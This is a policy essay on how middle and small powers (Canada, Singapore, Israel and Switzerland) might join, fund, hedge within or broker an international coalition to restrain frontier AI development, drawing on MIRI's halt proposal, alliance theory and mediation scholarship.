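In the weakest-link model, a small state has leverage only after the great powers have agreed to stop, or are close to doing so. At present the weakest links are the United States and China, so restraint by anyone else adds almost nothing. A Canadian policy adviser said in June 2026 that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser proposed that middle powers build a coalition with more leverage.

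Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for all-out war, when a country may spend everything it can on defence however much its allies spend. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. The exception could matter a great deal for a halt to AI development, which MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares with such a wartime alliance. The paper notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual GDP at the peak, and predicts that a halt would cost much less.

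If every government saw superintelligence as that kind of threat, free-riding would mostly stop being a problem. In MIRI's scenario, however, only one of the two great powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. The other has serious doubts about going ahead, and other governments and companies range from supportive to hostile. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has an ordinary peacetime reason to leave the burden to others.

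### Can a coalition do without small states?

MIRI also argues that a halt could work without universal membership, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them with ASML's lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make comparable chips.

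Inspections of the coalition's data centres would also keep outsiders from secretly renting computing power there. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, which would make it harder to move a laboratory abroad.

MIRI warns that a few researchers who moved to a non-member could make a large difference, because few people can advance frontier AI. Companies inside the coalition might also move banned work to countries without inspectors. Better algorithms developed outside could slowly reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs, though MIRI expects this would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. Even a harmless outsider would burden members, who would have to keep watching it.

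These problems give a coalition reasons to want small states as members, and an evader could use each of the four countries in a different way.

Singapore matters because of its role in the chip trade. Nvidia reported that customers with billing addresses there accounted for 18 percent of its revenue in the financial year to January 2025, although shipments to the country made up less than 2 percent of sales. Buyers often centralise their invoicing in Singapore for ordinary reasons, but an inspector tracking chips would want to see those invoices. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips, so its authorities can already help with enforcement when they choose to.

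Canada and Switzerland have many experienced AI researchers. A group that moved to Switzerland would also find the people and the supercomputer behind Apertus. Israel's chip designers might be the most valuable to a country trying to build its own hardware, though they would still need someone to manufacture their designs.

MIRI proposes to bring in reluctant states with rewards and penalties. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs covered. Outsiders would lose access to chips and could also face visa bans and import bans on their AI services. In the worked example, the rewards correspond to the payment of 2.8, and the penalties are a way to avoid paying it.

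The penalties would probably be enough for Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, provided both great powers imposed them. All three depend on trade with at least one of those powers and on chips the coalition would control. Israel is harder to coerce, since it kept American support after refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States led the agreement and China stayed out, the penalties would be weaker for everyone, since China could supply chips, though not yet the best ones, and buy AI services.

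On MIRI's argument, then, a coalition of both great powers could survive a few small holdouts, though it may not be able to ignore them. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and a data-centre hub such as Singapore could be one of them. A small state's best chance to bargain is probably while the coalition is forming, before the coalition has secured the chips already in other countries.

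### What the four countries spend on AI safety

Governments already contribute to one public good in AI, the testing of advanced models. Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore based its institute on Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, for which the government had announced S$50 million in 2022. Canada and Singapore, but not Israel or Switzerland, were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024.

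The table shows the announced funding relative to GDP and adds Britain, which runs one of the best-funded institutes. Singapore's funding is assumed to cover five years as well.

| | Announced public funding | Approximate amount per year | Per US$1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | US$7 million | US$3 |
| Singapore | S$50 million | US$7.5 million | US$15 |
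| Israel | No comparable figure | Missing | Missing |
| Switzerland | No comparable figure | Missing | Missing |
| Britain | About £66 million a year | US$84 million | US$23 |

These figures are announced budgets, not audited spending, and may have changed since. Reliable staff numbers are missing for all four countries. The figure for Singapore is probably too high, because the Digital Trust Centre also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. The missing figures for Israel and Switzerland should not count as zeros, since universities and cybersecurity agencies can test models without a separate institute.

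Canada's economy is about four times as large as Singapore's, but Singapore promised around five times as much relative to GDP. Part of that gap exists because Singapore's figure covers more than AI, but Olson and Zeckhauser would still predict the reverse based on size. Singapore may have a private reason to pay, as Portugal did. Its government wants companies to see the country as a trustworthy place for AI, and a good testing institute helps with that whether or not it makes anyone else safer.

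Canada looks more like a free-rider. To match Britain relative to GDP, it would have to spend about US$50 million a year, seven times what it announced.

Canada's most important contribution may be the work of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, though no budget includes it. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risks. BetaKit reports that more than 100 experts wrote the second edition. The British government has paid for the report's secretariat, so Britain bears much of the cost. All four countries nominated a member to the advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025, a useful step that cost them little. Switzerland will also pay to host the Geneva summit.

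This record partly supports the free-riding prediction. Canada signed the Call for Control and has spent modestly on testing, as predicted. Singapore also signed it but has apparently spent more relative to its size. Israel and Switzerland were not on the launch list, so if they have spent little, they might simply give the problem a low priority.

An AI inspectorate could charge each member state a fixed share instead of relying on voluntary contributions, and NATO's infrastructure budget suggests that small states pay more when everyone's share is fixed in advance. If the inspectorate cost US$450 million a year, roughly the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the bill were divided by the UN's assessment scale for 2022–24, Canada would owe about US$12 million a year, Switzerland 5 million, Israel 2.5 million and Singapore a little over 2 million. Under MIRI's draft,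 the Council's members would pay instead. With bills this small, a government that refused to join would almost certainly be objecting to something else, such as the inspectors themselves or the research it would have to stop.

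## Hedging between the United States and China

A government may be willing to pay its share of an AI inspectorate but still delay joining because the agreement is aligned with either Washington or Beijing. Singapore has tried to avoid choosing between them. It belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, but it has also signed texts that Washington refused to sign, and both Chinese and American technology companies operate there. Many scholars call this hedging, a term from finance for offsetting one bet with another.

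### What counts as hedging

The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik developed one of the most detailed accounts. Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, describes a state that bets on several policies that counteract one another, so that it can cope however a rising power behaves. He divides these policies by purpose:

- Some bring gains while relations are good. The state trades with the power despite political differences (economic pragmatism), draws it into regular talks and institutions (binding engagement), and supports it on selected issues (limited bandwagoning).
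- Others reduce losses if relations turn bad. The state keeps other powers involved so that none dominates (dominance denial), and improves its own forces and defence ties without naming an enemy (indirect balancing).

By this definition, a government is hedging only if it pursues both the gains and the insurance. Kuik found that Malaysia used all five policies towards China. Singapore used four, because it would not defer to Beijing on foreign policy.

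Evelyn Goh argued in *Meeting the China challenge* (2005) that hedging states "cultivate a middle position" so that they need not pick one side at the obvious expense of the other. She found that Southeast Asian governments feared Chinese domination, American withdrawal and regional instability, and hedged against all three.

Hedging differs from three simpler strategies:

| Strategy | What the state does | Example in AI |
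|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Arms itself or joins one power against another that it sees as a threat | Helps the United States keep advanced chips from China |
| Bandwagoning | Accepts a stronger power's lead, for safety or profit | Signs whatever its main supplier signs |
| Neutrality | Stays out of both camps | Joins neither power's AI initiatives |
| Hedging | Works with both powers and keeps a fallback | Uses models from both and joins forums open to both |

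Neutrality and hedging can overlap. Kuik (2026), in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, treats Malaysia's neutrality as a typical case of hedging because Malaysia actively builds ties with every power. A neutral state that only abstained would not count as hedging.

### The objection that almost everyone hedges

Nearly all small countries want both security and profit from the great powers, so they mix cooperation with caution. Haacke (2019), in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, objects that a definition based on mixed policies turns hedging into a residual category. He compared studies and found that they disagreed about which states were hedging. Kuik classed Vietnam as a heavy hedger, for example, while Darren Lim and Zack Cooper classed it as an emerging American partner. Singapore was the only country the studies consistently counted as a hedger. Haacke and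 Ciorciari (2022) still called the term's meaning "deeply contested".

Haacke's remedy is to separate risks from threats. A state hedges against harm that might come later, and balances or bandwagons in response to a danger it already sees. He proposes three indicators:

1. Official language: leaders who hedge talk about what could go wrong, whereas leaders who balance describe another state's conduct as a present danger to vital interests.
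2. Military measures: surveillance and modest joint exercises are compatible with hedging. A build-up to deter or defeat a particular state is balancing.
3. Alignment signals: a hedger leaves both powers unsure whom it would side with if the danger became real.

Haacke applied these stricter criteria to the South China Sea, where China has built military bases on artificial islands. Malaysia still counted as a hedger, but Singapore, the region's standard example of hedging, counted as balancing against China. Singapore's prime minister had described international law and open sea lanes as matters of survival. The country was also buying advanced submarines, hosting American surveillance aircraft and training far more closely with American forces than with Chinese ones.

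Haacke deliberately left most economic ties out of his test, so his findings don't establish how Singapore behaves in AI. A state can lean towards Washington on maritime security and still buy technology from both the United States and China. Comparable indicators for AI would be whether officials treat dependence on either power as a risk, whether the government admits suppliers from both, and whether its memberships leave any doubt about its alignment.

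### When a state can hedge

Hedging makes sense while a state is uncertain about the danger it faces. Roy (2005), in *Southeast Asia and China*, argues that a government balances when a threat is certain and compelling. With AI, the danger may come from the technology as well as from a rival state, so a government convinced that uncontrolled superintelligence was close would care less about whose agreement it joined.

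A hedging state also needs two partners it can use. Haacke quotes Goh's remark that some Southeast Asian states "hedge because they must", since they have few options, while others hedge because they have leverage with both sides. Goh placed Thailand and, to some extent, Singapore in the second group.

Finally, hedging requires the great powers to tolerate it. Simón and Figiaconi point out that scholars have paid little attention to how great powers respond to hedging. Their own work examines "high-value" hedgers, whose location or capabilities give a great power reason to accommodate them. Singapore's port and data centres might put it in this group.

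American tolerance for hedging has recently declined. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States containing what Kuik calls "poison pill provisions", which might let Washington prevent Malaysia from forming close ties with China. Some observers concluded that small states could no longer hedge, but Kuik disagrees, partly because the two powers are at peace and a country can offset concessions in one sector with gains in another. Even in easier times, though, hedging has had mixed results. *When Hedging Fails*, a study of smaller powers, notes that it harmed some of them.

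### What a hedger would sign

A hedger's decision about an exclusive bloc depends on three costs. Let E be the cost of staying out, in lost chips, investment or goodwill. Let R be the cost of the rival power's reaction if the state joins, and F the value of the freedom it gives up. A hedger joins only if

E > R + F.

If both powers can sign a text, R is close to zero. If the wording is also loose, F is close to zero too, and even a small diplomatic gain is enough reason to sign. A hedger should therefore sign inclusive, vague declarations. It should avoid an exclusive bloc until E becomes large, or until so many others have joined that the rival cannot easily punish them all.

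If the United States led a restraint agreement and China rejected it, R would be high for any country that trades heavily with China. If both powers joined, R would disappear and a hedging country would have little reason to wait.

One could use the inequality to justify almost any signature after the fact by claiming that E must have been large. The account should therefore count a government as hedging only if it keeps its ties with the rival after joining, rather than dropping them and changing sides.

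### Technology ties with both powers

All four countries trade with both powers, but their technology ties are far less even.

| | With the United States | With China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | American chips and cloud services; shared air defence | Government barred Huawei from 5G networks in 2022; limited opening to Chinese electric cars in 2026 |
| Israel | Nvidia's research operation; joint statement on an AI partnership, January 2026 | Shanghai port company runs a terminal at Haifa; government screens foreign investment |
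| Singapore | Large American cloud investments; Pax Silica | Alibaba and Huawei investments; an Alibaba model underlies one version of the national language model |
| Switzerland | Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer; Google's engineering centre in Zurich | Free-trade agreement since 2014; Huawei supplied the mobile operator Sunrise's 5G network |

American officials have not always treated all four countries as close partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries by their access to advanced AI chips. Canada was among 18 partners with almost free access, while Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in a middle group whose imports faced limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In the months between, Singapore and Switzerland could see what they might lose from a low rank in the American system, as could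 Israel, even though it had been far more loyal to the United States.

### Singapore

Singapore spreads its technology ties more deliberately than Canada, Israel or Switzerland. When it reopened its market to new data centres in 2023, the government chose four proposals. Two came from the American companies Microsoft and Equinix. The other two came from GDS, a data-centre company with Chinese roots, and a consortium that included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

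Singapore also hedges in its choice of AI models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops a family of language models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can therefore develop its own applications without relying on a single foreign model family.

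*State Capacity and Strategic Feasibility under Algorithmic Geopolitics* (Ku, 2026) compares Singapore with Taiwan and Estonia. Ku defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep governing while relying on foreign technology, and sees hedging in AI as a way of managing that dependence. Taiwan hedges within the constraints of its role as a producer, and Estonia through the institutions it belongs to. Ku calls Singapore's approach "governance-compensating hedging". Singapore's testing tools and its guidelines for cloud services and data centres seem to fit the label, since they give the government some control over technology it does not own.

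Singapore's openness to both the United States and China also exposes it to pressure from both. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal, even though Manus had moved its headquarters.

Singapore's membership of Pax Silica is harder to fit into the hedging account. Singapore joined this exclusive American initiative at the start, when few other members could share any Chinese displeasure. By Haacke's standard, this counts against hedging because it makes Singapore's alignment less ambiguous. In defence of the hedging account, the declaration is loosely worded, Singapore needs American chips, and the Alibaba-based model came out only weeks before the signing. Singapore then endorsed the Call for Control, which Washington opposed.

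On balance, the membership is slight evidence against the claim that Singapore sits midway between the two powers. It fits the weaker claim that Singapore leans towards the United States in hardware and security while keeping its options open with China in software and trade.

Hedging may soon become harder. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter, which warned that governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

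Kazakhstan has joined both groups. If Singapore also joined both and Washington accepted this, the case for hedging would be much stronger. If Singapore instead cut useful Chinese ties to satisfy Washington, its membership would look more like bandwagoning.

### Israel

Israel once had more freedom to deal with China. It agreed to sell China an airborne radar system called Phalcon, then cancelled the sale in 2000 under American pressure. In 2015 it gave a Shanghai company a 25-year concession for a new port terminal at Haifa, where American warships dock. After complaints from Washington, Israel set up a committee in 2019 to advise on the security risks of foreign investment. The committee covered sectors such as communications and infrastructure but initially left out most of the technology industry.

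Israel's room to hedge has since narrowed further. In November 2025 Israeli media reported that the army was taking Chinese-made cars back from officers because it feared the cars' cameras and sensors could leak information. Two months later Israel and the United States signed their joint statement on AI and other critical technologies.

By the stricter indicators, Israel is not hedging, at least in AI. It restricts Chinese suppliers where security is involved, and both Washington and Beijing know which side it would take. It also did not sign the Paris statement or the Call for Control, the kind of broad, loosely worded texts that a hedger would sign. Israel still buys a great deal from China, which a broad definition of hedging could count as an offsetting policy.

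### Canada

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Carney said that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers should act together, because each would negotiate from weakness if it faced a great power alone. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons" and "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies.

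Only days before, Carney had been in Beijing, where Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff and China agreed to cut its duties on Canadian canola. President Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Carney replied that Canada had no intention of seeking a free-trade agreement with Beijing. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico lets the other members terminate the pact with a country that signs a free-trade agreement with a "non-market" economy. Canada has therefore been bound by a clause similar to Malaysia's poison pill since 2020.

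In June, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition against AI risks. BetaKit, citing CNBC, reported that Carney had agreed the United States could lead one. Washington had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models just before the summit, so his answer looks like a retreat from the position he took at Davos.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if Carney's aim is to limit what the United States can do alone. A coalition without Washington would have no control over most frontier developers, while one that Washington led might give Canada a say. Agreeing that the United States could lead is also weaker than asking it to. The remark is known only from a second-hand report, so it can't support much more interpretation. Carney signed the Call for Control three months later without the United States.

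Whether this is hedging depends on what Canada is insuring against. Goh's later essay for the Asan Forum, *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (2016), does not count countries as hedging if they have a treaty alliance with one of the two great powers, because their alignment is already clear. That rules out Canada, a US ally. In technology, Canada has moved further from China. In June 2025 it ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to close its Canadian business.

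But Canada seems to be insuring itself against American unreliability, mainly through other middle powers. Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026) reports that Canadian companies won better access to EU public contracts. Chan (2026) asks whether "hedging" is still the right word for this kind of diplomacy, now that governments see risks from both Washington and Beijing. "Diversification" seems a better word for Canada's policy, since its fallback is Europe and Cohere, and China plays only a small part.

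### Switzerland

The law of neutrality obliges Switzerland to stay out of wars between states, but it does not require equal treatment in trade or technology. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, for example. The Swiss government could therefore join an AI supply-chain initiative without breaking the law of neutrality, although the choice might be politically awkward.

Trade exposes Switzerland to both powers, but more to the United States. In August 2025 Washington imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates for any country. In November it agreed to cut the rate to 15 percent, and Swiss companies promised large investments in the United States. Switzerland has also been negotiating an update to its free-trade agreement with China since 2024.

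Switzerland meets some of the indicators for hedging. Its government worries about rival spheres of influence, and American and Chinese companies supply its networks and laboratories. It signed the inclusive Paris statement and apparently stayed out of Pax Silica. Its absence from the launch of the Call for Control fits hedging less well, because the Call was loose enough for a hedger to sign. Unlike Singapore, Switzerland also shows little sign of balancing one American AI commitment with a Chinese one. Its AI policy looks closer to neutrality combined with ordinary trade.

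### Whether AI leaves less room than trade

Trade is easy to hedge because a country can shift it in small, reversible steps, such as sending China a few percent more of its exports and the United States a few percent less. AI requires larger commitments. Brookings argues that as foreign systems spread through factories and public services, data accumulates inside them and workers learn skills tied to one platform. Switching then becomes expensive, so a government has to secure its alternatives early.

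Countries have the least room to hedge on hardware, because one that wants the best chips can't credibly threaten to buy them from China instead. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings notes that relying on these processors leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction, even though its models will be Japanese. American export rules also cover some foreign chipmaking equipment made with American technology.

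Countries have more room to hedge with models, because several Chinese developers publish their weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model after relations break down. Brookings describes these models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. They would have been a useful fallback during the June restriction on Anthropic's models, though a country would still need chips to run them.

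Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers build shared capacity in some layers of AI and accept dependence in others. It expects the United States to resist even this, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and materials that American companies need, which gives Washington a reason for restraint. Singapore, Switzerland and Canada have less of this protection. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) suggests that governments like these join as many AI safety groupings as possible, much as countries collect trade agreements. But Capri thinks alliances and mistrust of Beijing will pull middle powers towards Silicon Valley first.

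AI leaves small states less room to hedge than trade does, mostly because of chips. An agreement to restrain AI would leave even less. If the United States led one without China, Singapore might have to let American-backed inspectors into data centres that Chinese companies use, and it could hardly satisfy both governments with careful wording.

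## Brokering between blocs

A small state that cannot satisfy both great powers with careful wording may still be useful to them as a broker. To gain influence over AI this way, Singapore and Switzerland should offer to broker for both sides and join neither. Singapore has brought American and Chinese researchers together, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit. Meanwhile, American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 discussing AI directly.

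### How a broker gains influence

The American sociologist Ronald Burt explained the broker's advantage in *Structural Holes* (1992). A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have little contact. Someone who knows people in both groups hears news from each side early and can decide what to pass on and on what terms.

Suppose three American laboratories (A1, A2 and A3) all talk to one another, as do three Chinese ones (C1, C2 and C3). The only link between the groups is Singapore (S), which talks to A1 and C1:

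A2, A3 – A1 – S – C1 – C2, C3

There are nine possible American–Chinese pairs, and any message between them has to pass through S. Small changes can quickly weaken this position.

| Change in the network | Share of the shortest American–Chinese routes that run through S |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Switzerland also starts talking to A1 and C1 | 50% |
| C1 stops talking to S | 0%, and the groups lose contact |
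| A1 and C1 start talking directly | 0% |

A host that introduces A1 to C1 therefore loses its role as go-between. Burt's typical broker benefits while the groups stay apart, but David Obstfeld (2005) described a second type, who introduces people so that they can work together. A small state that wants an AI agreement has to be the second type, and can expect goodwill and a good reputation rather than lasting control over what the others hear.

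Burt tested his idea on 673 supply-chain managers at an American electronics company. Senior executives gave higher ratings to the ideas of managers whose contacts spanned gaps in the company, and these managers also tended to earn more. But Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui (2007) studied four Chinese technology companies and found that bridging gaps hurt people's careers, especially where colleagues expected strong loyalty to the group. A state that deals with both blocs could likewise end up trusted by neither.

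Another problem with applying Burt's theory to states is that American and Chinese officials already know how to reach each other, whereas two departments of a company may not know what the other is doing. The officials need a broker only when direct contact is politically awkward or when neither side believes what the other says.

### Hosts, go-betweens and mediators with inducements

Brokers in international politics differ in how much they do:

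- A host provides a safe place that both sides accept, and handles security and protocol. Singapore spent about S$16 million on the meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in June 2018. The two leaders signed a short statement, but their next summit collapsed and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.
- A go-between carries messages and explains each side's position to the other. In the hostage crisis of 1979–81, Iran refused to negotiate directly with the United States, so Algerian diplomats travelled between them. In the final settlement, each government made its commitments through Algeria.
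- A mediator with inducements can reward agreement or make refusal costly. The United States helped secure the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel with large amounts of aid, including new air bases for Israel.

Kyle Beardsley and colleagues (2006) compared mediation styles in international crises. Mediators who used pressure and rewards were the most likely to get a formal agreement, but those who only helped the parties communicate did more to reduce tension in the long run.

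Small states are mostly limited to hosting talks or acting as go-betweens. A rich one can sometimes offer financial inducements, as Qatar did when it pledged $500 million for Darfur, where it had mediated between Sudan's government and rebel groups. But no sum that Singapore or Switzerland could offer would persuade Washington or Beijing to slow AI development.

### Whether a broker must be impartial

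Many scholars of mediation doubt that a mediator must be impartial. Saadia Touval and William Zartman argued in *International Mediation in Theory and Practice* (1985) that parties accept a mediator because of what it can get for them. A mediator with close ties to one side may be the only one able to win concessions from that side.

Andrew Kydd (2003) gave a second reason, which concerns whether the parties can believe a mediator. Suppose a mediator warns Washington that Beijing will abandon the talks unless the United States drops a demand. A mediator that cares only about reaching an agreement would say this even if it were false, so Washington has reason to doubt it. An American ally that wants the United States to win the demand has no such motive, so its warning is easier to believe.

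Kydd (2006), however, concluded that a mediator that strongly favours one side can offer little reassurance when each side fears that the other will sign an agreement and then cheat. But Isak Svensson's study of civil wars (2009) supports the case for biased mediators. He found that they were more likely than neutral ones to produce settlements with detailed arrangements such as power-sharing.

Singapore's closeness to the United States might make its warnings more credible in Washington while the powers bargained over the limits in an AI restraint agreement. Once inspections began, the same closeness could make Beijing doubt a Singaporean inspector. Switzerland has more credibility than Singapore as an inspector but less influence over either side.

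### Tran's theory of technological swing states

Singapore and Switzerland could also broker by testing and certifying AI systems. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that this role gives some middle powers influence because AI systems are hard to understand. These countries, which Tran calls technological swing states, have real technical capacity and useful ties to both the United States and China, but they cannot impose rules on others. Their strengths can include good research, a key place in a supply chain, infrastructure such as data centres and submarine cables, or a voice in standards bodies, though a country does not need all of these to qualify.

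The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, even with complete access to its weights. One well-known model classed huskies as wolves because the pictures had snow in the background. Methods for explaining outputs afterwards can contradict one another about the same output.
2. Companies and governments have little reason to make models more open, since secrecy protects commercial leads and military advantages. Tran cites an estimate that open models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months.
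3. Regulators therefore check procedures, through documentation, tests, audits and certificates. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials without knowing exactly how every drug works.
4. Influence then passes to whoever runs procedures that others trust. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a capable state with ties to both can certify those claims or reconcile the two countries' rules.

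Tran adds that opacity extends beyond the models. Governments also disagree about what counts as safe AI, and they do not know which power's technology will prevail. Not knowing which will prevail gives them a reason to delay commitments, as hedging states do.

Three countries provide the evidence, each with its own strategy.

| | Strategy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay and hedging | More than half its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. It won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. |
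| Singapore | Selective alignment: separate partnerships with rival powers on specific tasks | Much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres. Industry groups have used its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, as a template. |
| India | Normative intermediation: changing how others define the problem | At the 2023 G20 summit it shifted attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Similar language appeared in later AI negotiations. |

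The South Korean case shows influence most clearly, because the waivers let two companies keep supplying factories that American export controls threatened. However, South Korea was bargaining for its own companies rather than connecting Washington with Beijing. Its influence came from the world's dependence on Korean memory chips, which it would have had even if every AI model were easy to understand. Tran notes that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was considering withdrawing the waivers, so the influence may not last.

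Singapore fits the idea of a trusted certifier better, though there is little evidence that others rely on it. Companies have adopted its framework, but Tran gives no example of the American or Chinese government accepting a Singaporean certificate in place of its own checks. In India's case, many developing countries wanted more attention to development anyway, so the later wording may owe less to India than Tran suggests.

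Tran acknowledges several of these limits. The paper covers only three cases and leaves out Canada, among others. It uses network theory as a way of thinking and does not measure anyone's position in a network. Tran also does not claim that a central position directly causes influence, or that the three governments followed deliberate strategies. Some of the American evidence was already out of date, because the paper illustrates American oversight with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

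The larger difficulty is in the fourth step, since a Singaporean tester will not understand a model well if nobody does. The tester also needs access, which the developer can refuse, as British testers reportedly found with Mythos 5.1. Swing states can therefore offer credible procedures only if someone more powerful gives them access.

A restraint agreement might not depend much on understanding models. MIRI's draft limits computation, and inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing why a model gives a certain answer. The great powers would hide the location and use of their chips from each other. A neutral inspector could help, but the draft gives the main role to American and Chinese inspectors, who would presumably trust their own observations more than a third party's.

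Switzerland already does technical work of this kind for the ban on chemical weapons. Its Spiez Laboratory is one of the laboratories that analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that Spiez had found a different substance. The OPCW replied that this substance came from a control sample included to test the laboratory's work. Spiez had the technical credibility that Tran describes, but a great power still disputed the findings.

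### Singapore as a convenor

Singapore's clearest attempt to bridge the two sides was a one-day meeting on AI safety on 26 April 2025, when many AI researchers were in the city for a major academic conference. About 100 people from 11 countries attended. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from MIT, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes.

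The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides research into three areas:

- Assessment: measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause.
- Development: building systems that reliably do what their designers intend.
- Control: monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

The document also identifies work that rivals could share without giving away an advantage. It compares this with aviation, where competing manufacturers exchange safety information because a crash harms the whole industry. Focusing on such work makes agreement easier but leaves out the questions a restraint agreement would depend on, such as how much computation each side may use and who may inspect its laboratories.

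The Singapore consensus was among researchers and committed no government to anything. There is no clear sign that any government changed its policy as a result. In June 2025, a month after its publication, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial purpose. The Singapore meeting may still have been worthwhile, since a later agreement would need researchers on both sides who use the same terms, but that benefit is hard to measure.

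The meeting also took place eight months before Singapore joined Pax Silica, so it shows that Singapore could attract Chinese researchers when its position in American technology policy was less formal. A similar meeting now would better test the prediction that brokers lose trust by joining a camp, because it would show whether Chinese researchers still come as readily.

Singapore uses its other main forum, the Digital Forum of Small States, to connect small states with one another, and perhaps to have more influence with the great powers. The forum began in October 2022 as a branch of the wider Forum of Small States, which had 108 members by 2024, more than half of the UN's membership. The United States and China are too large to belong.

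In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States* (cited here under IMDA, Singapore's digital policy agency) as a guide for the forum. When Singapore, as convenor, asked members what they needed, they reported shortages of money, data and trained people, and feared that global discussions of AI rules would overlook their circumstances. Twenty-four other countries, including Switzerland and Finland, contributed to or supported the work. A Slovak ministry commented in the guide that building consensus makes small states more visible and widens the markets open to their companies.

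The voluntary guide collects examples of national practice, such as Estonia's training of public officials. No public evidence shows that any member has copied a policy from it, though some may have. It mainly covers using AI and managing ordinary risks, so a country's support for it is weak evidence of whether that country would accept limits on frontier models. Singapore's practical gain is contact with officials in dozens of capitals, some of whom would be useful allies if negotiations on an AI agreement began.

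### Switzerland and the Geneva summit

Switzerland has long experience as a go-between. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, which includes passing messages between the two governments when they are close to war. It also hosted the American and Chinese governments' first dedicated meeting on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended without a joint statement.

The Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 will be much larger and more public. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the first priority is AI as a source of innovation, prosperity and social progress, and the second is the conditions for developing and using AI reliably and responsibly. Governments, international organisations, scientists, companies and civil society will all take part.

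The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the work. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to keep governments working together on an expensive scientific project. She will help choose the summit's themes, recruit senior participants and encourage any initiatives that come out of it. The budget is nearly six million francs. Private sponsors can also contribute, but ICTjournal reports that they are not allowed to influence the official agenda or the political results.

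Switzerland wants mainly AI ministers, rather than heads of state or government, to attend its summit. It will also invite representatives of the previous hosts, Britain, South Korea, France and India. cash.ch reports that Rösti, the minister in charge, said this would make the discussions more "concrete". Ministers are probably better than presidents at working through a testing standard. But an American or Chinese minister could not promise to limit frontier AI unless the president had already agreed, so the choice of guests fits a summit with modest aims.

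The summit's two main goals are to promote Switzerland as a location for AI companies and to make progress in international cooperation. A broker can have its own interests, commonly prestige and investment. The two goals could conflict, given Rösti's view that too many rules could keep companies away.

Rösti expects the summit to produce a joint declaration. Seven months beforehand, there is no agreed text, and no government appears to have changed its policy because of the summit. A demanding declaration looks unlikely, because the Swiss government has already opposed using the summit to start work on a treaty. Geneva could be more useful if testing experts from both great powers met there and continued working together afterwards.

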